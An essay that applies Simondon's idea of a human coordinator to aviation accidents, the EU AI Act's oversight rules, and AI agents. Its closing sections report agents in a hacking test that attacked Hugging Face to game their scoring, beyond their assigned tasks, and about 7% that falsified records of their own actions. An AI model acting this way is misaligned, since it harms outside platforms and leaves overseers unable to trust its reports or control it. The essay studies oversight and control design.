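On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. At about 2:10 a.m. UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes earlier, so two copilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand.

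The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructs what followed. The pilot at the controls made large side-to-side movements and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, which the BEA, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed partly to startle. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled: its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, and nobody survived.

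This closely matches what Bainbridge described in 1983. The autopilot flew the aircraft until conditions became difficult, then handed control to the crew. AVweb reports that neither copilot had training in flying by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. The correct speeds came back within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling and the crew no longer understood what it was doing.

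The accident also shows the value of automatic protection. Normally an A330's flight computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. They need consistent speed readings to do this, so when the readings disagreed, the computers turned this protection off. The pilot's movements were dangerous mainly because the computers no longer corrected them.

The stall warning was also ambiguous. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the sensor data as invalid and silenced the warning. Later, when the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. Silence could mean either that the aircraft was flying normally or that the computers had rejected the data. Deciding what a signal should mean to its receiver is a coordinator's work in Simondon's sense, but someone had to do it years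 before the flight.

In 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed a lower court's decision and convicted Air France, which trained the pilots, and Airbus, which built the aircraft, of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". It did not blame the crew, who had four minutes to make sense of what was happening. Airbus (2026) is appealing to France's Court of Cassation and objects that the judgment contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions.

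### Überlingen

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany points the other way. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a device that obtains the altitudes of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates the time to a collision as

*τ* = *r* / *v*,

where *r* is the distance between the aircraft and *v* is the speed at which they are closing. At that altitude, TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend when *τ* falls to about 35 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 kilometres an hour would then be almost 12 kilometres apart. The devices also exchange signals, so that if one orders a climb, the other orders a descent.

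The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction and kept following the controller, who repeated the order to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, and all 71 people on board died. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have passed safely.

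This is strong evidence against the idea that a human must interpret between machines. The two devices had already coordinated a solution without an interpreter. The controller did not know what instructions they had given, and even told the Tupolev's crew to look for the other aircraft on the wrong side. TCAS was open to signals from the other aircraft but closed to the controller, and this closure would have saved everyone if the crew had trusted the system. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

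The crew hesitated because the rules did not consistently settle whether TCAS or air traffic control took priority, and the Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in very similar circumstances, and Japanese investigators had asked for a clearer international rule. Nobody made TCAS and air traffic control compatible in time. Simondon's coordinator was therefore missing at Überlingen, but the coordinator's job was to write a rule in advance rather than to direct the aircraft that night.

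Following the machine is not always right either. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after automatic protection software pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The pilots who counteracted the software were right about what the aircraft was doing. TCAS deserved trust because it had good information and because the same response works in almost every encounter between two aircraft.

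### Attention, fatigue and time

Simondon's account of the coordinator leaves out tiredness. The controller at Überlingen was working two workstations alone, late at night, while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and part of the system that warned of conflicts. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens but could not get through to Zurich. Simondon admired control towers as key points of a network, but how well a key point works depends on whether the people in it are rested and have working telephone lines.

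Simondon does not discuss vigilance either. A conductor has something to do in every bar, while someone who looks after well-matched machines may have nothing to do for hours. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research that connects automation with thoughts unrelated to the task. The better a coordinator has arranged the machines, the more likely such mind wandering becomes. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A coordinator has to stay among the machines to be there in an emergency, but risks becoming an inattentive overseer.

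One way to keep people involved is to let them act at the same time as the machine. In a car with shared control, the driver and the steering system both turn the wheel, and each responds to the other's force. With traded control, only one of them steers at a time. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the two in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* and conclude that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. Shared control resembles the coupling of human and machine that Simondon considered the real subject of cybernetics, so their conclusion gives that idea qualified support.

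The evidence is less clear for ordinary partial automation, in which the car steers and the driver watches. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier studies disagree about whether it changes drivers' mental workload, although some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

Time pressure is the clearest reason to let a machine act alone. Bainbridge, who was no enthusiast for automation, wrote that failures that happen within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. She thought engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Automatic emergency braking in cars is a good example, because a driver who looks up too late has no time to coordinate anything. Jessica Cicchino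 of the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as similar cars without them.

But people also sometimes invent solutions under pressure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although their procedures and automatic systems depend on it. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit almost at once, long before the checklist called for it. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision, and everyone survived. The early start kept the flight computers powered, so the aircraft still had the stall protection that Air France 447 lost five months later.

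## Human oversight of AI: supervisor or coordinator

People are poor at watching machines that rarely fail, yet laws on AI often require someone to watch. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act is a detailed example. Some of its duties fit Simondon's overseer and others his coordinator.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups under the Act. The first consists of systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or identifying people by their faces. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift.

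Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, rather than the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

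- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An additional rule covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there.

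None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### One overseer for each system

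Most of the list describes an overseer, who watches a single system and accepts, rejects or stops what it does. The stop button gives this person no more margin than the start button on a press. Stopping the system also helps only if it is safe to do so. A bank can switch off its credit-scoring system and let applicants wait, but a self-driving car on a motorway has to leave the traffic first.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the duties because it gives an overseer no independent way to check an answer. The two-person rule is better. If each checker misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if both see the system's confidence score before they look at the faces, they may make the same mistakes. The rule can also lapse at borders and in police work, where a false match can deprive someone of their freedom.

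The duties to understand the system and interpret its output are closer to coordination. So is the provider's duty to design for oversight, because the provider must decide in advance what each signal will mean to the person who receives it. The Act therefore requires much of the coordinator's work to be done before the system is sold. This is sensible, because the coordination missing at Überlingen was a rule that someone should have written beforehand.

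However, Article 14 deals with one system at a time. Suppose an employer uses one program to filter CVs and another, from a different company, to score interviews. If each wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates, and the errors are independent, the two together reject 19%, but each overseer sees an error rate of only 10%. Article 14 does not require anyone to examine the combination, which would be the main task of Simondon's coordinator.

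### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted to exclude cases in which a person is formally involved but decides nothing, such as a soldier pressing "fire" whenever a lamp lights up. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions.

The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who can understand what the system can do and appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

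A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a system can have an overseer and still fail to meet these conditions. A test car running Uber's driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. This was a failure of tracking, since the car did not respond to a morally relevant fact. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

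Tracking resembles Simondon's margin of indeterminacy because both require a machine to respond to something outside it, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also specify what it must respond to. A missile that follows any source of heat has a margin, but it fails the tracking condition if it cannot distinguish a tank from an ambulance. Their definition favours the coordinator over the overseer in that it does not require anyone to watch the machine continuously. A collision-avoidance device can be under meaningful control while it acts alone, if its designers understood the encounters it would face and remain answerable for it.

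Requiring a system to track human reasons leaves open whose reasons count when people disagree. For example, a credit-scoring system can closely track a bank's wish for few defaults while ignoring an applicant's wish for a fair hearing. Simondon's account has a similar gap, since "making machines compatible" does not settle whose interests they should serve.

### Whether oversight excuses flawed systems

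Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 article. He argued that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that they mostly can't. Requiring oversight also does harm, he argued, because it lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify, on the grounds that a person has the last word, and shifts blame for errors from the agency and the developer to front-line staff.

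The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis* illustrates the pattern. The court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial formula's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. It required written warnings about the formula's limits and relied on judges to use their discretion. A judge who cannot see how the formula weighs its factors has little basis for deciding when to disregard its estimate.

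Green proposed requiring agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that persist after providers have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Green's objection is therefore less damaging to the Act than to policies whose only safeguard is human discretion.

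Another reply is that the power to override a decision matters to the person it affects, even if it does not raise average accuracy. An applicant whose income the bank has recorded wrongly needs someone who can correct the record and reverse the decision. This is a good argument for appeals, where the person affected brings new information, but a weaker one for routine approval, where the overseer sees only what the machine has already used.

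Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepted in 2023 that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and argued that institutions should therefore build distrust of them into the rules. Airports do something like this when their X-ray machines occasionally add a weapon to the image of a bag to test whether the screener notices. Such tests would produce the evidence Green asks for. His criticism is convincing against untested oversight, but it does not show that all oversight is useless.

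### Maintenance instead of mastery

Reigeluth takes the criticism of control further in his abstract for Iapaolo and colleagues' panel on Simondon and AI. He thinks Simondon's technical culture depends too much on individual knowledge, because AI systems are now too large and complex for any one user to master. He would base it instead on groups that share knowledge, skill and care for these systems, drawing on studies of people who maintain infrastructure. In their report, Iapaolo and colleagues summarise his proposal as a move from mastery to maintenance. Luuk Stellinga told the same panel that discussions of human-centred AI wrongly reduce it to keeping humans in control.

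Article 14's list of powers leaves out a good deal of useful maintenance work. A credit-scoring system trained when interest rates were low may misjudge borrowers after rates rise, even if no single decision looks wrong. Someone who compares predicted and actual defaults every month will find the error sooner than someone who approves decisions one by one.

But maintenance assumes that the system should keep running, while Green asks whether an agency should have adopted it at all. Maintainers also need the authority to shut a system down, which is a form of control. Reigeluth's proposal is therefore a better account of how people can understand large systems than of who should decide about them.

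### Reviewing and directing AI agents

Software companies already depend on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. In June 2025, the technology chief of one company set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

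The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. A person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

These percentages imply that for every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. Human reviewers commented on about 65 of these, up from about 39 before the change, so they were not doing less. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

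The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the worst defects, or human approval had never caught many. Either explanation weakens the case for having a person approve every change. The researchers caution that their measures miss some defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also note that review spreads knowledge of the code among engineers. Without human review, fewer people may know how the programs fit together, which a coordinator needs to know.

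AI developers also use AI to build new models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with humans still involved, but was not significantly speeding up the whole process. Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic the following month. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

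Google's finding that humans remained involved does not show what role they had, because it could describe both an engineer who tells an agent to fix a typing error and one who redesigns how two programs exchange data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more specific, reporting that the company's staff set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. These are decisions about ends, which Simondon reserved for living individuals.

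The clearest recent example of coordination is in mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result has 43.1 million lines, which would take about 500 days to read at one line a second without a break.

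In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors and publish the blueprint that the agents started from. People could not have overseen the work line by line and did not need to, because a small program at the core of Lean checked the logic. The proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, and the team consulted experts in the field about the errors.

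This is very close to what Simondon had in mind, with people arranging the relations among machines and leaving the execution to them. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case because Lean can check whether a proof follows from its definitions, so people mainly have to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend. No comparable program can check whether a credit policy is fair or software is pleasant to use.

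### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, AI agents coordinated without any person arranging it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in a test of hacking skills, and each was meant to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them made contact through a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

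Some agents had received tasks that were impossible, though the test's developers had not intended this. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents divided the labour. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Agents developed conventions for claiming shared equipment and for vetoing one another's actions, although these sometimes failed. Some ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the results would help the group. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

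This refutes Simondon's claim that a set of open machines needs a human being to organise them and interpret between them. The agents understood one another's messages, and one of them did much of the organising. Simondon might answer that the agents derive from human language and that people built the network they used. That is true, but it would show only that people made the ensemble possible, not that it always needs a person to organise it.

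Simondon's claim can survive as a view about what people ought to do. The agents coordinated well enough to pursue a high score, which was not what the engineers wanted from the test. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the agents failed the tracking condition, because they responded to the scoring and not to the reasons for having a test. This could happen without any agent changing its ends in Simondon's sense. The danger came from a relation among the machines that the test's designers had assumed did not exist, as it did with the German solar panels that would all have switched off together.

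But putting a person among the agents would not have been enough. Seventy thousand messages in five days is about one every six seconds, day and night. Even METR's investigators, examining more than a thousand very long records afterwards, had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A human coordinator of such an ensemble has to work mostly through its design, deciding which machines can communicate and what will cut them off, and needs other machines to monitor it as it runs.

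### Whether safety calls for less indeterminacy

The July incident suggests a general objection to Simondon. If openness let the agents combine, safety may require machines with less indeterminacy. An engineer certifying a brake or a medical device wants to know what it will do, and a machine that does only one thing is easier to trust.

Part of the objection confuses being open to correction with being unpredictable. The confusion is easy to make because Reigeluth's abstract uses "margin of indeterminacy" partly to mean the relative unpredictability of AI systems. In information-theoretic notation, unpredictability is *H*(*y* | *s*), the uncertainty about the operation *y* that remains once the signal *s* is known. Responsiveness to the signal is *I*(*s*; *y*).

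Suppose a machine is equally likely to receive a command to stop or to continue. It always continues when told to, but obeys the stop command only nine times in ten. Then *H*(*y* | *s*) is about 0.23 bits and *I*(*s*; *y*) about 0.76 bits. If engineers make it obey every time, the first figure falls to zero and the second rises to one bit, so the machine becomes both more predictable and more open to correction. This change serves both safety and Simondon's ideal, since he never counted noise as part of the margin.

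The distinction answers only part of the objection, because a machine without any randomness can still surprise people if it responds to very many signals. A machine with 20 independent yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible combinations, which an engineer could test in twelve days at one a second. With 40 inputs, the tests would take about 35,000 years. A language model accepts vastly more combinations, so nobody can establish how it will respond by testing them all, even at a temperature of zero. A wide margin therefore makes a machine less safe, and developers have to decide whether its wider range of uses is worth the risk.

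It also matters whose signals a machine is open to. In July the agents were highly responsive to one another, which made it harder to keep them on task. A safer design would close them to each other's messages and keep them open to a command to stop. Sometimes a machine should be closed even to the people responsible for it. An insulin pump is safer if no signal, including a mistaken one from its owner, can make it deliver a lethal dose.

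Simondon's theory allows such closures. He wanted indeterminacy concentrated at critical points, and he gave the coordinator the job of adjusting it. A good coordinator will often have to reduce a machine's margin of indeterminacy. The objection refutes only the simpler idea that a machine is better the more signals can influence it.

A further difficulty, which Simondon did not foresee, is that a machine may interfere with its own oversight. A stop signal works only if the machine cannot interfere with it, and an overseer's judgement is only as good as the records it relies on. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some entries about their own actions, so far only in small tests. These agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, not a person, but a human reader would have seen the same false entries. A machine open to correction therefore needs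 a channel that it cannot alter, which means that safety requires the machine to be closed at that point.
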